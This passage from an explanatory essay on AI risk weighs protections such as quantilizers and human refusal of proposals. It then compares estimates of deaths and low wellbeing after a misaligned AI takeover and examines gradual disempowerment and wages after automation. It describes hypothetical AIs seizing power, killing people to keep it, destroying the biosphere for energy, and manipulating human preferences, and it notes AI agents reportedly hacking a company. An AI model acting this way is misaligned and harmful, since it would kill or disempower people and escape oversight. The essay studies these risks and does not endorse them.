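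Reducing q adds rather little benefit for the extra risk. If the benefits of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution and the AI ranks them correctly, the top 1 per cent are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the top millionth are 4.9 standard deviations better. Choosing from the top millionth instead of the top 1 per cent therefore less than doubles the gain, but it raises the ceiling on harm from 100 times the ordinary level to a million times. The trade-off is even worse when the errors in the AI's scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that, if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than it does, choosing only among plans with ever higher scores eventually yields no more true value than choosing at random.

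In theory, these limits hold even when an AI is far more powerful than people. Greater intelligence only changes which ordinary actions a quantilizer ranks highest, and the inequality holds for every possible ranking. But the limit on harm is only low if the expected harm from ordinary actions is low when a very powerful system carries them out. A developer who wants results that people couldn't have achieved also has a strong reason to loosen the restriction.

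When people can refuse proposals, they lose the good ones they wrongly turn down and the time they spend deciding. In the example above, a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time gets 7.6 from the robot instead of 9. This loss is modest for decisions that people understand. Refusal is the only one of these protections that uses baseline value directly, and it allows results far outside ordinary human conduct, provided people can recognise those results as good.

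A large gap in power undermines that condition. People who can judge a new hospital may have no idea how to judge a redesign of the world's financial system. Accepting it is then a gamble, while refusing everything means giving up most of what the AI could offer. Refusal also protects the baseline only while people can still return to it. If they have let an AI run all the farms and nobody remembers how to grow food, turning down its next proposal won't restore the life they had before it came.

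The protections can be combined. If a quantilizer keeps expected harm below 0.1, and people refuse four-fifths of its harmful plans, expected harm falls below 0.02. This assumes the most harmful plans are no harder to recognise than the rest.

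## How many people would die or live badly, according to existing estimates?

If every protection failed, misaligned AIs might carry out a takeover, which means seizing effectively all power from humans. Several researchers have estimated how many people would die in a takeover. Others, without assuming a takeover, have estimated how likely AI is to cause mass death or widespread misery, so their figures also depend on how likely a takeover is. Both groups at least implicitly measure the loss against baseline value.

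### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, or roughly 4 billion, and would have about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone.

He defines death broadly. It includes changing someone so drastically without their consent that they become a very different person, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. It also includes uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, unless the person would accept this on reflection. He defines extinction as a takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

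Greenblatt considers three causes of death, and industrial expansion contributes the most to his estimate. After a takeover, the AIs or their successors might build factories and power stations as fast as they could. This could boil the oceans, or the AIs might dismantle the biosphere for energy and materials. If they had no motive at all to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this expansion.

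But AIs with such prospects would give up very little by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would lose some resources in that time because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. If the reachable galaxies disappeared at a steady rate over ten billion years, a year's delay would lose one part in ten billion. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so even a very slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

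The AIs might have picked up this concern in training. Others, such as aliens the AIs expect to meet, might also offer them something in return for sparing people. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which two parties that never interact each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

He gives several reasons why slight concern might not be enough. An impatient AI might regard a month's delay as a large loss, although it would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to protect people could fall behind. An AI might also never get round to protecting people, just as people and organisations rarely act on their tiniest priorities even when doing so would take almost no effort.

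Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least slight concern for people, and a 20 per cent chance that this concern isn't enough to protect them. On these figures, people are safe from industrial expansion in about 68 per cent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.80). He also thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of much stronger concern, which lowers the chance that concern isn't enough to 15 per cent and raises the share of takeovers in which people are safe to 72 per cent. After allowing for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at about 25 per cent, which includes a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

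People could also die in the takeover itself. AIs might kill large numbers of people to improve their chances of winning or to hold on to power afterwards, and failed attempts could kill many more. Greenblatt thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill for these reasons, because they would be less sure of winning without it. But sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a while.

Finally, the AIs might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans are prominent in training data, so an AI could develop strong preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its values would probably come to care about something less specific than the state of the people now alive.

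| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Deaths when it doesn't kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | adds about 14 percentage points to expected deaths |
| Seizing and keeping power, if expansion has not killed everyone | 5 per cent | adds about 20 percentage points |
| Active motives | 4 per cent | a further 4 per cent chance of many deaths |

Greenblatt doesn't show how he combined these figures, but treating the causes as independent gives nearly the same totals. The chance that some people survive is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78 per cent, so the chance of extinction is about 22 per cent, compared with his estimate of about 25. If humanity survives, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people, the takeover 21 per cent and active motives perhaps 3 per cent. These groups overlap, so the total is about 36 per cent, compared with his 35. Using his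 rounded figures, expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51, or about half of all people.

The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that the AIs would care about humans at least a little. One commenter on Redwood Research's post found the argument's structure reasonable but put that chance at only 10 to 15 per cent, because people who knew how to give an AI lasting concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. If we replace 85 per cent with 12.5 and change nothing else, the share of takeovers in which people are safe from industrial expansion falls from 72 per cent to 11.

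### Would an AI that took over be indifferent?

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would destroy humanity for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The AI could use the energy in the biosphere to work faster. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If the AI captured the Sun's entire output, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival, and killing them would probably be easier than watching them all.

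An AI that found people useful might still get rid of them once it could make something more useful out of the same atoms. Soares points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but thought this was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought that a powerful civilisation could protect itself against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would not need to kill them for its own safety. With so little at stake, even a tiny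 preference for people being alive or dead would decide whether the AI killed them.

Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on many other goals with no obvious benefit to anyone alive. Christiano thought it very hard to be confident that an AI would have no such concerns, especially for the civilisation that created it. He was more worried about war between AIs. They would gain almost nothing as a group by all expanding a few days sooner, but one that got a few days ahead of the others might end up with a much larger share.

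Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. He accepted that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans. As in the argument from fragile values, this would be only a proxy for caring about humans themselves. He expected the AI to build an improved imitation of humans, which he doesn't count as survival, much as people who set out to preserve nature might also redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

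They therefore disagree mainly about whether an AI that took over would be indifferent to the people alive at the time, and less about what an indifferent AI would do. Evidence from current systems is weak. The language models that Mazeika and colleagues tested preferred outcomes in which more people lived, which fits Christiano's view slightly better. But those models had no power to reshape the world, and their answers don't show whether they valued real people or something that only resembles them.

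Both men have since made more alarming statements. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks there is a real danger that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results. His statement does not specify how many people would die afterwards. Soares told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies.

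### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

An estimate that half of all people would die can be an average of much more extreme outcomes. There are several reasons to expect a takeover to kill either nearly everyone or hardly anyone. If an AI cared too little to stop the oceans from heating up, people would fight back, and it would probably kill them to end the resistance. Societies also tend to withstand damage up to a point and then collapse. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses.

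Killing about half of humanity also requires an unusual combination of power and restraint, because an AI strong enough to kill 4 billion people could probably kill 8 billion unless something stopped it or it chose to stop. Airliner accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill no one, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of impact speeds and angles leaves about half the passengers alive.

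One forecast based on this reasoning gives a 29 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. On this forecast, an AI takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people in expectation. We can reproduce that figure by assuming that a takeover always kills more than 1 per cent of people, and half of them on average in the intermediate cases: (29 + 4)/37 = 0.89.

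But a takeover might kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 33/47, or about 70 per cent. The argument about resistance is also strongest for an AI that people could seriously threaten. A superintelligence might be able to disarm people without killing them, and even slight concern for them could be enough to make it do so. Continental disasters also often kill only part of the population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, although the plague had no intent to kill and couldn't change its methods.

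### Forecasts of people living badly

Greenblatt and Soares concentrate on deaths. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of very low wellbeing among survivors. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger of AI. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community.

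The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Their forecasts hardly converged. The median fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the concerned and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

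The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause at least one of three severe harms within the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or an average life evaluation below 4 out of 10. The median forecast was 40 per cent among the concerned and 30 per cent among the sceptics. The concerned placed most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of it later.

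The life evaluation score is the median country's score on the 0 to 10 ladder described earlier. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at 5.684. A score below 4 would mean that at least half of all countries were below 4. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about this outcome separately only for the period up to 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
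| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Life evaluation below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Life evaluation below 4, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Life evaluation from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Life evaluation above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |

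The last four rows assume that people have deployed powerful AI and that at least half the population is still alive. The table leaves out the chances that nobody develops powerful AI or deploys it widely.

The sceptics thought very low wellbeing was more likely than the concerned did. Adding up the medians, which is only approximate, gives 6.5 per cent for the sceptics and 3 per cent for the concerned. Low wellbeing made up about six-sevenths of the severe harm that the sceptics expected by 2100. It made up only about an eighth of what the concerned expected, because they mostly feared that everyone would die. So when the two groups give similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years, they may have quite different futures in mind.

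Which outcome contributes more to the expected loss depends on whose forecasts are used. If a score of 4 is treated as a world average and the neutral point is 0, a fall to 4 would mean a loss of 10.8 billion WELLBYs a year, and extinction a loss of 44 billion. On the sceptics' forecasts, the expected annual loss is at least 0.7 billion WELLBYs from low wellbeing and about 0.03 billion from extinction. On the concerned group's forecasts, it is at least 0.3 billion from low wellbeing and 6.8 billion from extinction. Over a longer period, extinction would count for relatively more because it is permanent.

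The row for AI without human direction comes closest to a superintelligence that makes decisions people dislike, but it is much broader because it also includes accidents and gradual effects on society that no system intended. The country with the closed towns might not count at all, since its average score could rise while the villagers' scores fell.

One of the concerned participants lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe after giving more weight to takeovers that don't immediately cause extinction. They put the chance of a takeover without extinction at 10 per cent. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to its focus on extinction, because they thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

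### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace leads a series of much larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

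*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first edition of the survey, from 2016. The median probabilities were 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome, 25 for on balance good, 20 for neutral, 10 for on balance bad and 5 for extremely bad. These add up to only 80 because each is a separate median. By 2023, the median for extremely good had halved to 10 per cent, while extremely bad was still at 5. The mean for extremely bad was 9 per cent, down from 14 in 2022, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.

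The answer "on balance bad" best fits a world where people survive but would have been better off without AI. It has no threshold, so it could mean that life became slightly duller or that everyone fell to the Afghan level of 2022, and we can't convert it into a loss of welfare. The example given for "extremely bad" was human extinction. Grace and colleagues think most respondents who chose "extremely bad" had in mind extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, because respondents gave similar answers when asked about these outcomes directly.

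Asked directly about the chance of AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment, researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts conducted the next edition of the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Because the question covers both outcomes, a researcher who expected people to live comfortably but without any power could still give a high answer.

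About 10 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded. People who worry about AI might be more likely to answer such a survey, and a self-selected group can give very different answers. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question. But Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared in 2023 had responded at similar rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible opposite bias, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field.

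The wording of a question also affects the answers, though less for extinction than for dates. In 2024, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098, although these should be nearly the same event. In 2023, four versions of the question about outcomes as bad as extinction all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Those answers are fairly consistent, but the respondents may still know little about the risk.

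*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports another survey, about smaller catastrophes, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the answers don't show how many deaths the experts expected.

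### Estimates from past events

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked at how groups of similar events, called reference classes, had turned out, rather than asking people for their intuitions. He used these outcomes as a starting point for estimating the effects of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), and calculated the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070 and the share of humanity's resources that it would control.

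The estimates vary widely between classes. In one, he compared superhuman AI to a newly arrived species much more intelligent than the others, as humans were. The share of species driven to extinction ranges from 0 to 67 per cent, depending on which animals are counted, with a weighted average of 6.7 per cent. Another class consists of known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, and has a weighted average of about 0.005 per cent. He also considered governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems and defective products.

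Earlier inventions seem the most natural comparison, but none has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on what one assumed beforehand. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After n threatening inventions that didn't cause extinction, it puts the chance for the next one at

0.5/(n + 1).

The chance is about 6 per cent if the list has 7 such inventions, and 0.6 per cent if it has 81. These are close to the highest and lowest estimates he gives for this class. The difference comes from how finely one divides history, for example whether nuclear weapons count as one invention or several.

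Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 per cent depending on how he combines the classes. For the share of resources under AI control, he gets 5 to 60 per cent, with averages of about 16 to 26 per cent. On these comparisons, AI is much more likely to control a large part of the world than to cause human extinction. But an AI could also use those resources to make people better off. He describes the exercise as rough and recommends adjusting the results in light of other arguments.

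### Comparing the figures

The estimates look less contradictory once we take into account what each one assumes.

| Source | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Misaligned AIs have taken over | About 50% of people die; 25% chance of extinction |
| Christiano | AIs have taken over | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | High-level machine intelligence exists at some point | Median 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
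| Freitas-Groff | Superhuman AI exists | Averages of about 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Nothing other than AI causes extinction first | About 3% (concerned) or 6.5% (sceptics) for life evaluation below 4 by 2100 |
| Portfolio, on the 2024 survey | No takeover assumed | Median 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |

The overall chance of extinction from an AI takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That would require a more than 40 per cent chance of a takeover in that time if a takeover had only Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of causing extinction,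 but just over 10 per cent if a takeover nearly always killed everyone. Two people who agree on the chance of extinction can therefore disagree by a factor of four on the chance of a takeover.

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check these figures against past cases. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, and the probabilities he multiplies are guesses. Scripps News reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. That is a fair criticism of treating such numbers as measurements. But someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide how much caution is appropriate, and a very low estimate is as hard to test as a high one.

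The sceptics and the concerned could summarise each other's views well, but weeks of discussion barely changed their own. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group expected to learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The sceptics also said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. The forecasts were made in spring 2023, before some 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in summer 2026, so the forecasters' views may have changed.

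The evidence is thinnest on how many people would survive but live badly. Thousands of researchers have given a probability for outcomes as bad as extinction, but the forecasts for life evaluation below 4 come from at most 21 people. That count excludes one sceptic, whose answers Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard because of a mistake in the question's wording.

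## Would people live well if the AI no longer needed them?

People could live badly even if no AI attempted a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and firms serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need without any hostile act. This section mainly compares outcomes with baseline value, though the more comfortable ones also need comparing with best-case value.

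### How institutions could drift away from people

Votes and consumer choice give people some direct control over governments and firms, but much of their protection comes indirectly from being needed, and it works even if those in charge don't care about them. A firm has to treat its workers well enough to keep them. A government funded by income tax gains when its people are healthy and educated, and it has to worry about strikes and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

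AI then takes over human work and decisions, one job at a time, because it is cheaper or better. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. As institutions depend less on people, the direct controls people have over them, such as spending and voting, also weaken. Customers who have lost their wages have little to spend, and voters have less power to make governments respect their votes when they can no longer strike.

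Institutions also have incentives, such as profit, that only partly match what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to follow these incentives more aggressively than human employees did. Changes in one area speed up changes in another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can influence the news and the law, and both may then favour more automation. People could eventually lose their influence permanently.

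In the earlier example, a superintelligence decided to close the country's fishing towns, but the towns could also decline without anyone deciding to close them. Automated boats might catch the fish more cheaply than people do, while the government's revenue comes from data centres elsewhere. Each year, another clinic or bus route would no longer seem worth its cost.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing, though they may still grow richer. Under absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford what they need, and only this kind necessarily puts them below baseline value.

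The argument's weakest step is the claim that institutions would stop serving people they don't need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, but this doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered, because pensioners vote, their children work, and today's workers expect to grow old. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines could do only half of all work, governments and firms would still need people for the other half.

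### States that live on oil

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets its income from natural resources instead of taxes on its people's work. According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, such states tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes. Kulveit and colleagues also use the comparison, but they don't estimate the size of the effect.

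Researchers also disagree about whether oil wealth causes authoritarian rule. Countries with more oil wealth tend to be more authoritarian, but a badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed. The Gulf states were monarchies before anyone found oil there. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Studies that follow individual countries over time should help to separate cause from coincidence, but their results conflict.

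Weak political rights also don't always mean low welfare. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Venezuelans are very poor, but Saudis and Omanis live in fairly rich countries whose governments pay for schools and hospitals. All three governments have depended on oil, so that dependence alone can't explain how well people live.

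The small Gulf states fit poorly with the argument that people live well because they are needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up well over four-fifths of the population and do most of the work in private firms. Both economies depend on them, yet many live in crowded dormitories and can't become citizens. The citizens, whose work matters much less, receive secure public jobs and generous benefits. People there have benefited more from having a recognised claim on the oil income than from being needed.

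But rulers in the Gulf still have reasons to keep their citizens content. They need officials and police, and they can't be sure of surviving a revolt. An AI that ran the ministries and the security forces itself would have neither reason, so the oil states may show only a milder version of the problem.

### Wages after full automation

Workers can receive a smaller share of a country's income and still earn more. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though wages could fall in some sectors. Machines that do part of a job make workers more productive at the rest of it, but this leaves open what would happen to workers if machines did the whole job.

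*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. While many tasks still require people, labour is scarce and automation can raise wages. Once too few of those tasks remain to employ everyone, the surplus workers compete directly with machines, and wages drop to what a machine earns for the same output. Investment in new equipment can make labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save and invest. In the simulations where machines reach that point in 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as it would if present trends continued.

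Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about how far wages would fall. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, he finds that a worker's wage settles at or below

W = A · CEU,

where CEU is the computing power needed to replace her at the hardest task she can do, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. Suppose replacing an accountant for a year uses computing power that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods. No employer would pay her more than that, but if her work competes directly with the machines, firms would bid her wage up to it, because hiring her frees the computing power for something else. Her wage then stays at $60,000 even if the economy grows a millionfold.

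Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. The brains of 8.3 billion people would together perform at most about 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of the computers' total.

Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be higher than before AGI. Suppose a group of workers left the AI economy and formed their own without AI. They could produce as much as they did before AGI, so if the market had been paying them less than that, total output would rise when they left. But a competitive market already gets as much output as possible from its workers and computers, so it must be paying them at least as much as they could produce on their own. However, his starting economy has no computers, while today's wages already depend partly on them.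 The argument also assumes that the workers who leave would still have everything else they used before. If production requires land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

### When land runs short

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, concentrates on that exception. He uses a standard formula for output,

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

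where A is now the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, standing for any input that nobody can make more of. The exponents are also the shares of income that go to each. AIs that can do any job count as extra labour. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n⁻ᶜ, and the rent on an acre by n¹⁻ᶜ.

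The table works this out for a thousandfold increase in labour and capital.

| Land's share of income | Technology | Wage | Rent on an acre | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Unchanged | Half | 500 times higher | One-thousandth |
| 10 per cent | Ten times better | 5 times higher | 5,000 times higher | One-thousandth |
| 30 per cent | Unchanged | One-eighth | 126 times higher | One-thousandth |
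| 30 per cent | Ten times better | 1.3 times higher | 1,260 times higher | One-thousandth |

Better technology can more than make up for the fall in wages, but in this formula it raises rents by the same factor, so the last column doesn't change. People could buy more goods that take little land to produce and still struggle to buy food, unless farming needed far less land per meal.

Wages once couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers who couldn't afford to eat died, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. If AIs can replace people, wages could fall as far as the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He thinks rapid innovation could hold wages up for a long time, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent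 a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

People could still find work, but it might not pay enough to live on. They would have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a kind of work in which they are least far behind the machines, and could trade on that. This argument is often offered as reassurance, but comparative advantage sets no minimum for what the work would pay.

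Economists who have considered the question remain unsure. In the episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper. Benzell puts the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 71 per cent, up from 70 before he read the paper. Fradkin thinks it depends on the transition and gives no number.

### Ownership and transfers

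Barnett stresses that his forecast concerns wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends or benefits. In the first row of the table, wages halve while total output rises about 500-fold. Land rent is a tenth of the new output, or about 50 times the total former output. If everyone owned an equal share of the land, each person would receive about 50 times the former average income without working. Someone with no land, capital or benefits would earn half their old wage while land cost 500 times as much.

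It also matters whether the payment is fixed. A pension fixed at the former average income would cover the rent on only one five-hundredth as much land as before, though it would seem generous to a person whose wage had halved. A share of the rents or of the AI's output would keep pace with prices. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

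Governments might also find the income hard to tax. Robots generate income in the country where they operate, but much of the profit from AI comes from software, which a multinational can hold in any country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a foreign company that runs a country's AI, charges a licence fee for it and books the profit abroad. That country can easily collect a tax on robots, but the tax misses the profits that can be moved abroad, which are the part of the gain that lasts.

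Kulveit and colleagues have a more basic worry, which is that transfers would make people depend on the state for nearly everything just as it stopped needing them. *Position* urges governments to act early because a tax would be easier to obtain while they still need their voters, but a later government could repeal it. Owning land or shares directly isn't entirely safe either, because courts and police have to enforce property rights. If people had lost control of those institutions, they would keep their property only as far as the AI or its owners chose to respect their titles.

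Money can't make up for some losses. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls an autonomy right non-fungible if no quantity of goods would exactly compensate for losing it. A fisherman's say in whether his town survives might be such a right. Perrier also points out that a superintelligence could change what people want, so that they accepted terms they would once have refused. The usual economic case for letting markets run and compensating the losers assumes that preferences can't be manipulated in this way.

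### A billionth of the Sun

People need very little energy compared with what an AI could collect throughout the solar system. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A billionth of that, divided among 8.3 billion people, would give each person about 46 megawatts. This is about 19,000 times the 2.4 kilowatts that people now use on average, counting all fuels. Meeting present consumption would take only about one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output.

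They couldn't use all of that energy on Earth, because nearly all of it ends up as heat, and 4 × 10¹⁷ watts is about three times what the planet now absorbs from the Sun. Even around 150 kilowatts a person, 60 times today's use, would heat the Earth about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Anyone who wanted the full 46 megawatts would have to use most of it off Earth, perhaps in space habitats or distant computers.

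Energy is not a measure of welfare, and nobody knows how having 19,000 times as much of it would affect life satisfaction. But the calculation does show that an AI could take almost everything and still leave enough for everyone to live comfortably. People would then be poor only if they didn't receive their share, or received it on bad terms.

### Comfortable but permanently powerless

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats comfortable disempowerment as a likely outcome if AGI arrives soon. On this view, people neglect wild species when preserving them is costly, and mistreat farm animals because that makes it cheaper to get what they want from them. A mature superintelligence would have neither reason to treat people badly, so even the slight concern that Greenblatt considers would lead it to keep people alive and give them as good a life as their allotted resources allowed.

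People would never get much more than that allotment. The essay cites an estimate that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and people would keep a tiny fraction of one. Most people alive today might still gain a great deal compared with baseline value. But anyone who thinks a future with a billion times the resources would be a billion times as good would see a nearly total loss compared with the best case. Whether living under a kind ruler one can never remove is itself a harm is a separate moral question.

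The essay accepts that everything depends on this slight concern. One commenter called the resulting balance very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less than the essay supposes and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. The range between these outcomes may be wider than this suggests. If keeping people comfortable took one part in a billion of the AI's resources, its concern could vary a thousandfold and still be enough for it to provide that comfort but not enough for it to share control.

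Another commenter repeated Yudkowsky's comparison of the AI to a billionaire. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a $200 billion fortune is about $90, but most people can't get $90 from a billionaire by asking. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a billionaire would need about $750 billion to give $90 to everyone on Earth, while the AI would have only one humanity to provide for. But the commenter's broader point still holds that people have often failed to protect other species and indigenous peoples, even when doing so would have required little sacrifice.

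Humanity might also survive only on terms that few people would accept. A commenter suggested that an AI in a hurry might destroy the biosphere before making other arrangements for people. The essay's author replied that such an AI could still restore humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, but conceded that this "kills the presently living humans". A forecast that humanity will probably survive in comfort is much less reassuring if it counts that outcome as survival.

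People would also have no security beyond the AI's continuing goodwill. The essay suggests that a competent AI would prevent unintended changes in its own values, so a slight concern for people could last indefinitely. But this would also preserve any mistake in its idea of a good life for people, who would have no way to correct it.

### Could people stay useful?

People might have something to offer even a superintelligence. Benzell and Fradkin compare this to trade between people and ants. A person's time has other uses, so leaving some work to ants could be worthwhile, however weak they are. Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of this argument. Bees are an even better example, since farmers who could easily exterminate them keep them alive to pollinate crops. An AI could also preserve people in case they proved useful later.

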